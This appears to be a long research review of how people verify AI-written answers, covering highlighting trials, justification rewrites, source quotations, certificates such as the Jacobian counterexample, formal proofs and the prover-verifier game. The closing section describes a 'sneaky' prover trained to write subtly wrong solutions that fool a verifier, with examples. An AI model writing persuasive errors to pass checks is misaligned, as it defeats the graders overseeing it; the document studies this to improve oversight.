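Nguyen and colleagues made the plain version by removing the colours from the highlighted one, so the two versions differed only in colour. They randomly assigned each of 63 students to one version. Each student judged ten answers, drawn from a pool in which half were wrong, with two minutes per answer and no scratch paper. The models had made the errors themselves. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the group averages.

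| | Highlighted | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 47 s | 62 s |
| Correct answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers flagged | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| d′ | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| c | 0.45 | 0.11 |

Students worked faster with the highlights, but false acceptances rose from 28% to 45%. The main change was a stronger bias toward accepting answers, shown by the higher value of c, while sensitivity fell slightly. The evidence is stronger for the drop in wrong answers flagged than for the gain on correct answers. If the two groups were about equal in size and the published spreads are standard deviations between students, the drop is about 2.6 standard errors and the gain is less than one.

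Scoring may account for part of this difference. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded the student's judgment as "incorrect", so a time-out on a wrong answer counted as catching the error. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. But time-outs seem unlikely to explain the whole difference. Assuming no time-outs in the highlighted group, students without highlights would have had to run out of time on more than a third of the wrong answers but only about 7% of the correct ones.

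Nguyen and colleagues list some of the wrong answers that students accepted. One question was how many field goals an American football player kicked in the fourth quarter. The passage described two together and mentioned a third, game-ending kick a little later. The model highlighted the first two and answered "two". The highlights drew readers' attention to the two kicks that supported this answer and away from the third, which refuted it.

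In another case, a man had ¥90 towards a festival costing ¥420, and a youth club would pay a fifth of the cost. The model calculated the club's share as ¥84 but subtracted only the ¥90, giving a shortfall of ¥330 instead of ¥246. Every highlighted fact was correct, and the highlighting could not mark the subtraction the model had left out.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlighting still helps overall because models are usually right. Their figures imply that it raises the percentage of answers people judge correctly whenever fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. But that percentage is a poor measure when errors are rare.

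In a batch of 100 answers with 10 wrong, graders with highlights would catch 5.5 errors in 79 minutes, and graders without them would catch 7.2 in 104 minutes. Both groups would spend 14.4 minutes per error caught, so in this example highlighting saves time only because graders miss more errors.

### Why the trials disagree

| | Share wrong | Errors | Readers | Time limit | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
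| Zhou and colleagues | 90% | Injected, nine kinds | 125 undergraduates | None | Alternatives beat plain text |
| Lim and colleagues | 43% | Injected, one per solution | 50 students | None stated | Chain of thought best for localisation |
| Schröppel | 50% | Natural | 80 people online | None stated | No clear difference in accuracy |
| Friedman and colleagues | 47% | Injected, in the conclusion | 24 professionals | None stated | Medium length best, on few items |
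| Nguyen and colleagues | 50% | Natural | 63 students | 2 minutes | Highlights faster, more false acceptances |

The sharpest conflict is between Zhou's trial and Lim's, partly because they used similar names for different formats. Zhou's plain text was written in paragraphs. In Lim's trial, every format appeared as a list of steps, and students picked the faulty step by number. Lim's "simple" chain of thought was therefore closer to Zhou's stepped text than to the paragraphs that did badly. Both results are consistent with the idea that short, separate steps help and that a plan placed above them does not.

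The trials also differed in what they changed. Zhou and Nguyen kept the reasoning the same and changed how it looked, while Lim and Schröppel had the model write a new solution for each format. The second approach is closer to what happens when a developer changes a prompt, but it makes the effect of layout hard to separate from the effects of different wording or different errors.

The share of wrong solutions can even change which format gives higher accuracy. If Nguyen's students had behaved the same way, highlighting would have lowered their accuracy from 73% to 58% if 90% of the solutions had been wrong, but raised it from 78% to 82% if only 10% had been. A researcher who reported only accuracy could therefore recommend either format, depending on the share of wrong solutions, even if people read the same way.

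It is therefore puzzling that Zhou's students caught more errors with the alternative formats, which borrowed their colours from highlighted chain of thought. The students may have been reading for a different purpose. Someone who finds errors in the first few solutions will expect more and can use the colours to search for them, while someone who expects a correct answer and has two minutes may use the colours to confirm it. Zhou's students also had the summary to check against, and the solutions they read contained deliberately inserted errors, whereas the festival answer had no altered number to find.

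### The formats that readers prefer

In these trials, as with structured proofs, readers' preferences were an unreliable guide to which formats helped them find errors. Schröppel's participants rated the structured solutions easier to use than the ordinary ones and more useful, at 5.8 out of 7 compared with 5.4. But they were no better at judging the structured solutions, and may have been worse at catching errors in them.

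Students in Lim's trial compared the formats side by side. When asked which one made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 16 of the 50 chose the plan-first format and 15 chose sub-questions. Only 4 chose the chain of thought, the format that worked best for locating errors. Sub-questions also got the most votes for encouraging critical evaluation and for showing where the reasoning went wrong. But in the overall vote, the plan-first format beat the chain of thought by only 13 to 11, so the preference for plans was not strong.

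People may like a plan because it makes the solution easier to describe. When asked which format best showed how the steps relate, 15 students chose the plan-first format and 6 chose the chain of thought. Understanding how the steps relate is useful, but the steps can also be consistent with each other in a wrong solution.

The format people rate highest is sometimes also the one they perform best with. Zhou's students rated the graph highest for understanding and for finding errors, and those who used it also had the highest scores. Each student had seen only one format, though. The code-like steps were rated highest for engagement and the stepped text for future study, so a developer choosing a format from such a survey would get a different answer depending on the question.

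### Which features to use

Numbered steps have the best support. They did well in both Zhou's trial and Lim's, they add little text, and they let a grader say exactly where an error is. No trial has isolated the effect of the numbering, so its size is unknown. (Language models also locate their own errors better when the reasoning has clear divisions, according to *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), but that is weak evidence about people.)

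It is less clear whether stating what each step depends on helps. Zhou's graph showed these dependencies with arrows and scored highest, but its accuracy was not significantly higher than that of stepped text. Schröppel's clickable references brought no visible benefit. Both studies used short word problems, in which a step usually depends on the line above or on the question, so readers had little to trace.

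Longer solutions may be different. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, asked nine experienced users to find the errors in an example of a model's reasoning. Four said they could not trace its conclusions back to their premises, because the model kept revising and branching. Chen and colleagues then built a system that draws the dependencies between steps in traces that can run to a hundred steps or more. The 16 people they interviewed found the system helpful, but it also flags suspected errors, so the interviews cannot show how much the drawing helped by itself.

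Showing where quantities come from helps a grader notice a wrong number, but when the model chooses what to show, it marks the facts it used, and the grader also needs to see the ones it ignored. Software could instead mark every number in the question and give a different colour to those the solution never uses, though none of the trials tested this. The third kick in the football question would stand out. The marking would not help with the festival problem, where the solution used every number and left out a subtraction, and it would also draw attention to irrelevant numbers.

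There is no good evidence for an ideal word count. Schröppel's result is a reason not to repeat context in every step when the reader can see it a few lines above, but it doesn't justify removing a premise the grader needs to test a step.

Plans are best kept short or left out of the part a grader has to check. Lim's result is based on about two dozen wrong solutions per format, but the other trials give no evidence in favour of a plan. One sentence on the method would let a reader check the overall approach, as Weber's mathematicians did, without adding a second place for errors.

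Interactive controls have not yet been shown to help people find errors. Zhou's alternatives all had buttons, but they also had the side panel, the summary and the colours, so the effect of the buttons can't be separated from the rest. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) let 16 people edit a model's reasoning as a hierarchy of topics, and report that participants could quickly spot and interrupt faulty output. But the tasks were decisions with uncertain trade-offs, which are harder to score as right or wrong than a word problem.

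Interacting with an AI can also make people less thorough. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who answered an AI's clarifying questions before it responded spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the response, compared with 81 seconds for those who weren't asked any. They spent less time on both faulty and correct responses. They may have needed less time because the response suited them better, or they may have trusted it more because they had helped shape it. A static page with numbered steps beside the problem would avoid that risk and keep most of what Zhou's students had, but none of these trials compared such a page with an interactive one.

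## What added evidence exposes an error that clearer wording leaves hidden?

A better layout can put a faulty step next to a fact that contradicts it only if the answer includes that fact. The answer about the tiled floor omits it. The AI divided 7,200 square inches by 12 to get 600 square feet, and a grader who believes that a square foot is 12 square inches will accept this however clearly the AI writes it. Adding that four of the tiles cover a square foot could expose the error, because a floor of 600 square feet would then need 2,400 tiles, and this one has only 200.

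### Rewording a justification or adding to it

Zhu and colleagues measure how well a justification works with their balanced verifiability score. A rater first judges each answer without the justification. The answer can be right or wrong, and so can the rater, which sorts the answers into four groups. The score is the rater's accuracy with the justification, averaged over the four groups:

score = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) / 4

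A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, for being right about all the correct answers and wrong about all the others. A perfect rater scores 1. The table shows how accurately three small language models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rated two models' solutions to GSM8K problems.

| | OLMo2-7B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the model solved | 75.4% | 95.9% |
| *Rater's accuracy with the justification* | | |
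| Correct answer, rater right without it | 96.2% | 99.1% |
| Correct answer, rater wrong without it | 88.6% | 95.0% |
| Wrong answer, rater right without it | 72.3% | 26.3% |
| Wrong answer, rater wrong without it | 46.9% | 7.3% |
| Score | 0.760 | 0.569 |

DeepSeek-V3 solved far more problems, but the raters rarely noticed when it was wrong. More accurate models tended to score lower on all five sets of questions, mainly because raters missed more of their errors. One exception was Llama 4 Maverick on MATH500, a set of competition problems, where it solved 90% and still had the highest score of the seven models.

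The wrong answers may explain part of this pattern. A model that solves 96% of the problems fails mostly on hard ones, where a rater is likely to fail too. Some of the answers marked wrong may also be right. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems contain a serious error, but if the true share is close to 2%, these problems could account for almost half of DeepSeek-V3's failures.

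Zhu and colleagues made a more informative comparison by testing each of two small models before and after preference training, on four sets of questions. In preference training, developers tune a model towards responses that people or other models prefer. Splitting the wrong answers into the two groups above gives 16 comparisons, and raters caught fewer errors after preference training in 14 of them. Yet the overall score rose in six of the eight pairings of model and question set, because raters also accepted more of the correct answers. This looks more like a greater tendency to accept answers in general than a reduced ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

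Zhu and colleagues then tried to raise the score by having a language model rewrite solutions from three small models without changing the answers. Some rewrites changed only the wording, while others added information. The table gives the range of score changes.

| Change to the justification | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered, formal or simplified wording | −0.080 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.043 |
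| Comparison with alternative solutions | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
| External fact checks | – | +0.026 to +0.086 |

Better wording did not consistently help. On GSM8K, all three kinds of rewording lowered the score for all three models, and in all nine cases raters became worse at catching the wrong answers that had fooled them before. The rewriting model had to keep the answer, so it may have removed whatever had made a wrong answer look doubtful.

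This is consistent with the trials in which people did well with numbered steps. Numbering saves people from searching and remembering, but that helps a language model little when the solution is short.

Hedging barely helped either. Zhu and colleagues made a model's least confident answers sound uncertain, and varied how many they changed. If low confidence had reliably identified the doubtful answers, hedging only those should have worked best. Instead, hedging every answer or none usually worked best, and the gain was typically below 0.02.

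In the method that worked for mathematics, a model compares a solution with several alternative solutions to the same problem, then rewrites the original to point out the doubtful steps. In the festival problem, for example, the original solution left out the step of subtracting the youth club's ¥84 and got a shortfall of ¥330. If most of the alternatives subtract it and get ¥246, the rewritten solution can point out the missing step. Sometimes the warnings led raters to reject more correct answers as well as catch more errors, as happened for Llama 3.1 on MATH500.

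Comparison can make errors harder to catch when the alternatives share the same mistake. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions on which models tend to be confidently wrong, comparison made raters 10 to 23 percentage points worse at catching the wrong answers that had already fooled them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model had too little information to check individual facts. Seeing several solutions repeat the same misconception may also have reassured the raters.

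For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a fact checker. It judged each claim in a justification correct, incorrect or impossible to verify, and the rewritten version included a visible note after every claim it had flagged. This raised the score for all three models. But the raters were weaker than the fact checker, so they may have done better simply by believing it. A person who reads such a note learns that another AI disagrees, but can settle the matter only if the note gives a reason they can check.

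Nearly all of this evidence comes from language models acting as raters. In the one test with people, 19 university students judged answers to MATH500 problems without scratch paper or calculators. They saw justifications for half of the answers. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% of the time with them. Each figure rests on about 150 judgements, so the difference could easily be chance. The students may have been able to work out many of the answers themselves. Zhu and colleagues didn't show them the rewritten justifications, so it is unknown whether the two successful methods help people.

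### Sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial with people. The 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta suggested an answer to each question, and half of its answers were wrong. It gave the answer alone or added a one-paragraph explanation, three links to web pages, or both. Participants could follow the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

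| Theta's response | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Without sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. The choice of questions helps explain this, since Kim and colleagues picked ones that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right. Explanations made people more willing to accept both correct and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of correct answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, which is what a grader needs. When an explanation accompanied the sources, acceptance of wrong answers rose most of the way back to its original level.

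Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link to a source. Some said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, but that is a poor reason to accept it. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source chose the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. More careful people may be more likely to click, so the sources may not account for the whole difference. Even after opening a page that was probably accurate and relevant, people accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers.

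One problem is that the links came at the end of the response, and nothing showed which statement each page supported. A writer can instead attach a source to every statement and quote the relevant passage, or point to the exact cell of a table. Software can also copy numbers directly from the data, so the model can't miscopy them. These links save the reader from searching, but the reader can use them to check only the facts that go into an argument, and the error may be in how the writer reasons from those facts.

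In one answer, Theta put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, but concluded that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A link to a population table would confirm both numbers but wouldn't expose the error. To reject the answer, the reader has to notice that 213 million is only about half of 430 million.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This supports keeping a statement that could conflict with the answer, even if it looks redundant. The difference may also reflect the particular questions, since Kim and colleagues studied contradictions that were already in the AI's text instead of adding or removing them experimentally. People were still poor at rejecting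 wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. They accepted about 73% of the wrong answers that had no explanation, so a contradictory explanation did little more than undo the harm of a consistent one.

### Evidence without a verdict

An AI fact checker can give a person the pages it found, quotations from them, its reasoning and its verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested which of these help, using 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini models. The AI fact checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, and people working alone judged 75.1% correctly.

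People were still useful where the AI was unsure. The researchers ran the fact checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3%.

Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the fact checker's output for the uncertain sentences. Search results with word-for-word quotations worked best. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters who saw these results were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

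Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were correct 86% of the time when the AI was right, but were correct significantly less often than unaided raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. These raters had the same quotations available, but they probably relied on the AI's conclusion instead of reading the quotations for themselves. (Showing two opposed sets of reasoning and verdicts neither helped nor hurt significantly.) Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly warns that a rater who gets the answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI.

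The benefit of quotations didn't last. By a later round, the pool of raters had more practice, and unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations then made no significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing raters the full output with verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. An aid that works for new graders may therefore need to change as they improve.

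Jain and colleagues had earlier combined AI and human judgement. They kept the AI's verdict on the sentences it was confident about and used a majority vote of people who had quotations for the rest. This method was 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Part of the gain came from having several people vote on each uncertain sentence, so a single grader should expect a smaller gain.

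### When can the reader verify the answer?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. They give two examples in which an AI highlights text to support its answer. In the first, the AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted source that says so, so reading that sentence is enough to verify the answer. In the second, the AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, although the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. Every highlighted word is in the review, but a reader who looks only at those words will accept the wrong answer.

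The two examples use the same format, but only one works, because only that one highlights text that is enough to decide the question. This explains why rewording did so little in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, since it gave the raters nothing new to check the answer against. It is also consistent with the benefit of sources in Kim and colleagues' trial and of quotations in Jain and colleagues' study.

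However, the means to verify an answer are not enough. Most people in Kim and colleagues' trial had links and never opened one. In Jain and colleagues' study, adding a verdict took away the benefit of quotations without making them harder to read. Fok and Weld's argument is therefore better read as a requirement for explanations than as a prediction that they will help. A developer also has to ask whether the grader will check, and whether anything else on the page makes checking seem unnecessary.

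How much evidence helps also depends on what the grader could do without it. Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree, and suggest that a line showing 90% of the route through a maze might save the reader enough work to be useful. By the same reasoning, evidence should help least when the reader can already solve the problem. That would explain why justifications made no clear difference to Zhu and colleagues' students, and why quotations stopped helping the practised raters.

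An explanation can also help by showing that the answer is wrong, as the population figures for Brazil did. Fok and Weld accept this but expect it to be rare, because an AI often makes a mistake for a plausible reason. A contradiction in the text is a good reason to stop and check. But a right answer can come with a wrong explanation, so the contradiction refutes the answer only if one of the conflicting statements is the answer itself and the other is true.

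### Substitution and other certificates

A certificate lets the grader check an answer without reading the argument for it. For a word problem, the simplest certificate is often the answer substituted back into the question. In the festival problem, the man's ¥90, the club's ¥84 and the missing amount should add up to the cost of ¥420. With the model's answer of ¥330, they add up to ¥504, so the answer is wrong. This one-line check exposes the subtraction that the model left out, which highlighting could not mark.

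The grader has to use every condition in the question, though. A grader who forgets the condition about the club will add ¥90 and ¥330, get exactly ¥420 and accept the error. If the AI writes the check, it may leave out the same condition it left out of the solution, so it is safer for the grader to build the check from the question.

Substitution also can't show that an answer is complete. Suppose an AI solves x² = 3x by dividing both sides by x and gets x = 3. The answer passes the check, since both sides equal 9. But x = 0 is also a solution, which substituting 3 doesn't reveal.

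Fok and Weld imagine an AI that must say which of a maze's three exits is nearest to the start. A line to the chosen exit proves that a route of that length exists, but not that the other exits are further away. They conjecture that drawing the shortest route to every exit would help people decide. It probably would, but it would not fully prove the answer, because drawing a route doesn't rule out a shorter one.

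A full certificate would label every square of the maze with its claimed distance from the start, which is labeled 0. The grader checks that the numbers in connected squares never differ by more than 1. If that holds, reaching a square numbered 20 takes at least 20 steps, because each step changes the number by at most 1. Together with the drawn route to the nearest exit, this proves the answer. The check takes many comparisons, but each one is trivial, and a computer could do them all.

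### The Jacobian counterexample

A counterexample is a certificate that a general claim is false. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about polynomial maps. Such a map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, calculated by addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near a point. Where the determinant is not zero, nearby inputs give different outputs, so the map can be reversed locally. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

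In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in a casual post on X. He had found it with the company's Fable model, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports. The mathematician Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out the map in full. With u short for 1 + xy, it turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

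F₁ = u³z + y²u(1 + 3u)

F₂ = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(1 + 3u)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so if the conjecture were true, different inputs would always give different outputs. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A grader can confirm this by hand. At the second input, u and 1 + 3u are both −1/2, which gives:

F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

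F₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The determinant takes more algebra, but computer algebra software can expand it at once. The grader can also test it at random points. The determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 18. If it were not −2 everywhere, and the grader picked x, y and z at random from the whole numbers 1 to 1,800, it would still equal −2 at most 1% of the time, by the standard Schwartz–Zippel lemma. Two independent tests would reduce the risk to at most one in 10,000.

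Tao calls the whole verification "extremely quick", but he thinks it highly unlikely that anyone would find such a map by brute force, because a typical map of this size would have a determinant with as many as 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and here all of them are zero.

A grader can also check the map without understanding why it works. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, uses simple properties to explain which terms appear in the formulas, but not their coefficients. Tao describes a geometric explanation that mathematicians worked out afterwards. Such explanations may lead to new mathematics, but a grader needs to check only the determinant and the three points. That check disproves the conjecture in three dimensions and, by a simple extension, in higher ones. It doesn't settle the two-dimensional case, which was still open when Tao wrote.

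### The unit distance disproof

Other disproofs have no such short check. In the unit distance problem, Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n, and is at most n<sup>1+o(1)</sup>, where o(1) shrinks towards 0 as n grows. OpenAI (2026) announced in May 2026 that one of its internal models had disproved this conjecture. For some fixed δ above 0, there are infinitely many n for which some set of n points has at least n<sup>1+δ</sup> unit distances.

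No finite list of examples could disprove the unit distance conjecture, because it concerns what happens as the number of points, n, grows without limit. The reader has to follow an argument. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues (2026) give a shorter version that they verified themselves, outlined below.

1. Take a lattice, a regular arrangement of points, in a space with f complex coordinates. Choose one with many special points, whose absolute value is 1 in every coordinate.
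2. Collect the lattice points in a large window. Adding a special point to any of them, except near the edge, gives another point in the window exactly one unit away in every coordinate.
3. Keep only one coordinate. A complex number is a point in the plane, so the result is a set of points in the plane with many unit distances.
4. Count them. Suppose the lattice has at least u<sup>f</sup> special points, and v limits how skewed it is. If u is greater than 36v/π, and the relevant quantities stay fixed as f grows, the number of unit distances exceeds n<sup>1+δ</sup> for some fixed δ.
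5. Use algebraic number theory to show that suitable lattices exist for larger and larger f.

The last step relies on infinite towers of number systems and on theorems by Golod and Shafarevich. Number theorists know these tools well, but a geometer checking the proof may have to learn them or trust someone else. The first four steps don't prove the result unless the lattices exist.

Alon and colleagues made the proof easier to check by changing the argument as well as its wording. The AI had controlled the behaviour of many primes at once, but Will Sawin, one of the nine, saw that a single prime was enough. They also organised the proof around two lemmas, one that turns a suitable lattice into a set of points and one that supplies the special points. A reader can check each lemma separately, then check that the theorem follows from them. Their version would prove the theorem even if the AI's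 text contained a mistake, although OpenAI says outside mathematicians checked the original proof too.

Even an explicit example would be of little use here. The version by Alon and colleagues gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so n would need roughly 5 × 10³⁶ digits for n<sup>δ</sup> to reach 2. Sawin has since shown, according to OpenAI, that δ can be 0.014, but n would still need about 22 digits.

### What a person must check in a formal proof

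A long argument can also become a certificate if someone translates it into a formal language that a computer can check. Programs called proof assistants test whether each step follows from the rules of logic, earlier results and stated assumptions. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a proof of the unit distance result in 14,831 lines of Lean, a language for such proofs. A grader doesn't have to read every line, but someone must check that the formal theorem matches what the mathematicians meant, because the program can't check this.

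A small change in the statement can make a great difference. Compare these two:

- There is a δ above 0 such that, for infinitely many n, some set of n points has at least n<sup>1+δ</sup> unit distances.
- For infinitely many n, there is a δ above 0 such that some set of n points has at least n<sup>1+δ</sup> unit distances.

The first statement disproves Erdős's conjecture, while the second is trivial because it allows a different δ for each n. A three-by-three grid has 9 points and 12 unit distances, and 12 is about 9<sup>1.13</sup>, so a δ of 0.13 works for n = 9. Larger square grids also work, with δ eventually shrinking towards 0. Lean would accept a valid proof of either statement, and a hurried reader could mistake the second for the first.

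The definitions need the same care. If the formal statement allowed several points to occupy the same place, someone could put half of the n points at one spot and the other half one unit away. That would give n²/4 pairs at distance 1, far more than the theorem claims, but it would prove nothing about the original problem.

Even the Jacobian counterexample depends on definitions. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle. Software can calculate a polynomial's derivative by applying a rule to its symbols, but if someone enters the rule wrongly, a determinant of −2 proves nothing. Ramos and colleagues therefore also proved that the entries in their formal Jacobian are the true partial derivatives. They defined what a polynomial inverse is and proved that the map has none,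 which connects the calculation to the conjecture. AI's help in writing the proof is no reason to doubt it, since Isabelle checked every step.

This suggests that writers can make formal statements easier to check by using the same definitions to prove small facts that a person already knows. For the unit distance problem, they could prove that a three-by-three grid has exactly 12 unit distances. If the definition counted each pair twice, the proof assistant would get 24 and the mistake would be obvious. Such tests can't catch every bad definition, and they wouldn't reveal that the two phrases about δ were in the wrong order, so someone still has to read the theorem itself.

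A grader must also look for assumptions. Lean lets a writer mark a missing proof with a placeholder or accept a statement as an axiom without proving it. The proof in *Beyond the Library* has no missing steps, but it assumes two earlier results about the towers of number systems. The researchers compared both by hand with the original publications. This check matters because omitting one condition can make a true theorem false, and anything follows from a false assumption. A second formal proof, of about 33,000 lines, relies on the same two results, so it gives no independent evidence for them.

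A formal proof can be valid and still support a wrong answer to an everyday question. Suppose someone formalises the tiled-floor problem and defines a square foot as 12 square inches. The proof assistant will confirm that the floor covers 600 square feet. To find the error, the grader has to check the definition but doesn't have to read the proof.

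## Can models be trained to write solutions that people can check?

Numbered steps, quotations and checks by substitution all require someone to decide in advance what a justification should contain. A developer can instead train a model to write text that a checker judges correctly, and let the training determine the style. Kirchner and colleagues applied this idea to written solutions with the prover-verifier game, which they adapted from a 2021 proposal whose inventors had tried it only in toy settings.

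Researchers first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school word problems, rewarding only correct final answers. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high reward. The model got more problems right, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. Many of the answers were still correct, because the reward did not depend on whether anyone could follow the steps.

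### Completeness and soundness

The game has a prover, which writes solutions, and a verifier, which scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call a prover checkable if it and the verifier have two properties. Both properties come from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a limited verifier tests the claims of a powerful prover it has no reason to trust.

Completeness: for every problem, the prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it.

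Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, whichever prover of the same kind wrote it.

The definition requires both completeness (accepting correct solutions) and soundness (rejecting incorrect ones), because a verifier could achieve the first by accepting everything or the second by rejecting everything. Soundness also covers incorrect solutions that a prover wrote to fool the verifier, so a low rate of false acceptances in an ordinary batch is not enough. Neither models nor people can meet this standard perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues measured approximations to it, such as how much training a new prover needed before it could fool the verifier.

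In classical theory, the verifier is an algorithm that makes no mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) restates the two properties for a person who can make them. In one example, an organiser checks a conference schedule by picking its requirements at random, one at a time. Suppose a schedule breaks 10 of its 100 requirements. After 20 random checks, the organiser will still accept it about 12% of the time, even if they notice every broken requirement they check. If they also wrongly fail 1% of the good requirements they check, a perfect schedule will pass all 20 checks only 82% of the time. More checks lower both figures, so a fallible grader has to trade one property against the other.

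### A round of the game

Kirchner and colleagues used word problems with known answers, and gave half to the verifier's training and half to the prover's. In most of their experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier practises on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and learns to score the correct ones higher.
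2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles, which the prompt assigns at random. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's practice material, reset both models to their original state and start again.

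OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), shows the effect on one problem. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. Before the game, the model wrote that "it follows" that Shawna is 3² = 9, which hides that one 3 is Aliya's age and the other is the multiplier. After five rounds, the helpful solution repeated each relation from the problem just before using it, though nobody had told the model to show where its quantities came from.

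The sneaky solutions changed too. In the first round, one gave the father's age as 5 × 9 = 36. In the third, another calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. As in the altered cookie solution, the arithmetic is right but one number is wrong, because the first step uses the father's multiplier for Shawna. These are only two examples, but GPT-4's ratings of short passages also suggest that the flaws were becoming confined to one place. Over the rounds, the average passage in a sneaky solution became sounder, while the worst passage stayed bad.

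### Why the game needs two roles and a smaller verifier

Without the sneaky role, the verifier would train only on the prover's ordinary mistakes. The prover could then raise its score with some feature that the verifier happened to score highly, because there would be no persuasive errors to train the verifier to ignore it. Only the helpful role rewards the model for writing correct solutions clearly.

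Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version with no roles that rewarded the prover only for a high score. The verifier became harder to fool in several tests, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. That comparison comes from a small pilot with design problems, so it is weak evidence.

The helpful and sneaky roles have to produce similar-looking solutions, because otherwise the verifier can score the style and ignore the mathematics. To measure the similarity, the researchers trained a very small model to guess which role had produced a solution. Its guesses were almost perfect by the end of the first round but little better than chance in the last. With a different reward, which always put the assigned role ahead of the verifier's score, the two kinds of solution stayed easy to tell apart and the training worked less well.

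Results were similar for verifiers with between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's compute, but training became unstable at 1/10,000. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father contained repeated promises to introduce "useful notations" and gave the amount he had paid as 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round.

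Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work, while a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size. A large verifier may also solve the problem itself, in which case clear steps would do little to raise the score. They did not test these explanations and acknowledge that better training settings might have made training work in both cases.

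### What the people could check

In the main trial, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They became slower and less accurate when the solutions came from the model trained only for correctness. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained model. Their performance fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a grader is most needed.

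With the prover-verifier game, the contractors became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, they judged the helpful solutions about as well as the original model's solutions, although the trained model solved many more problems.

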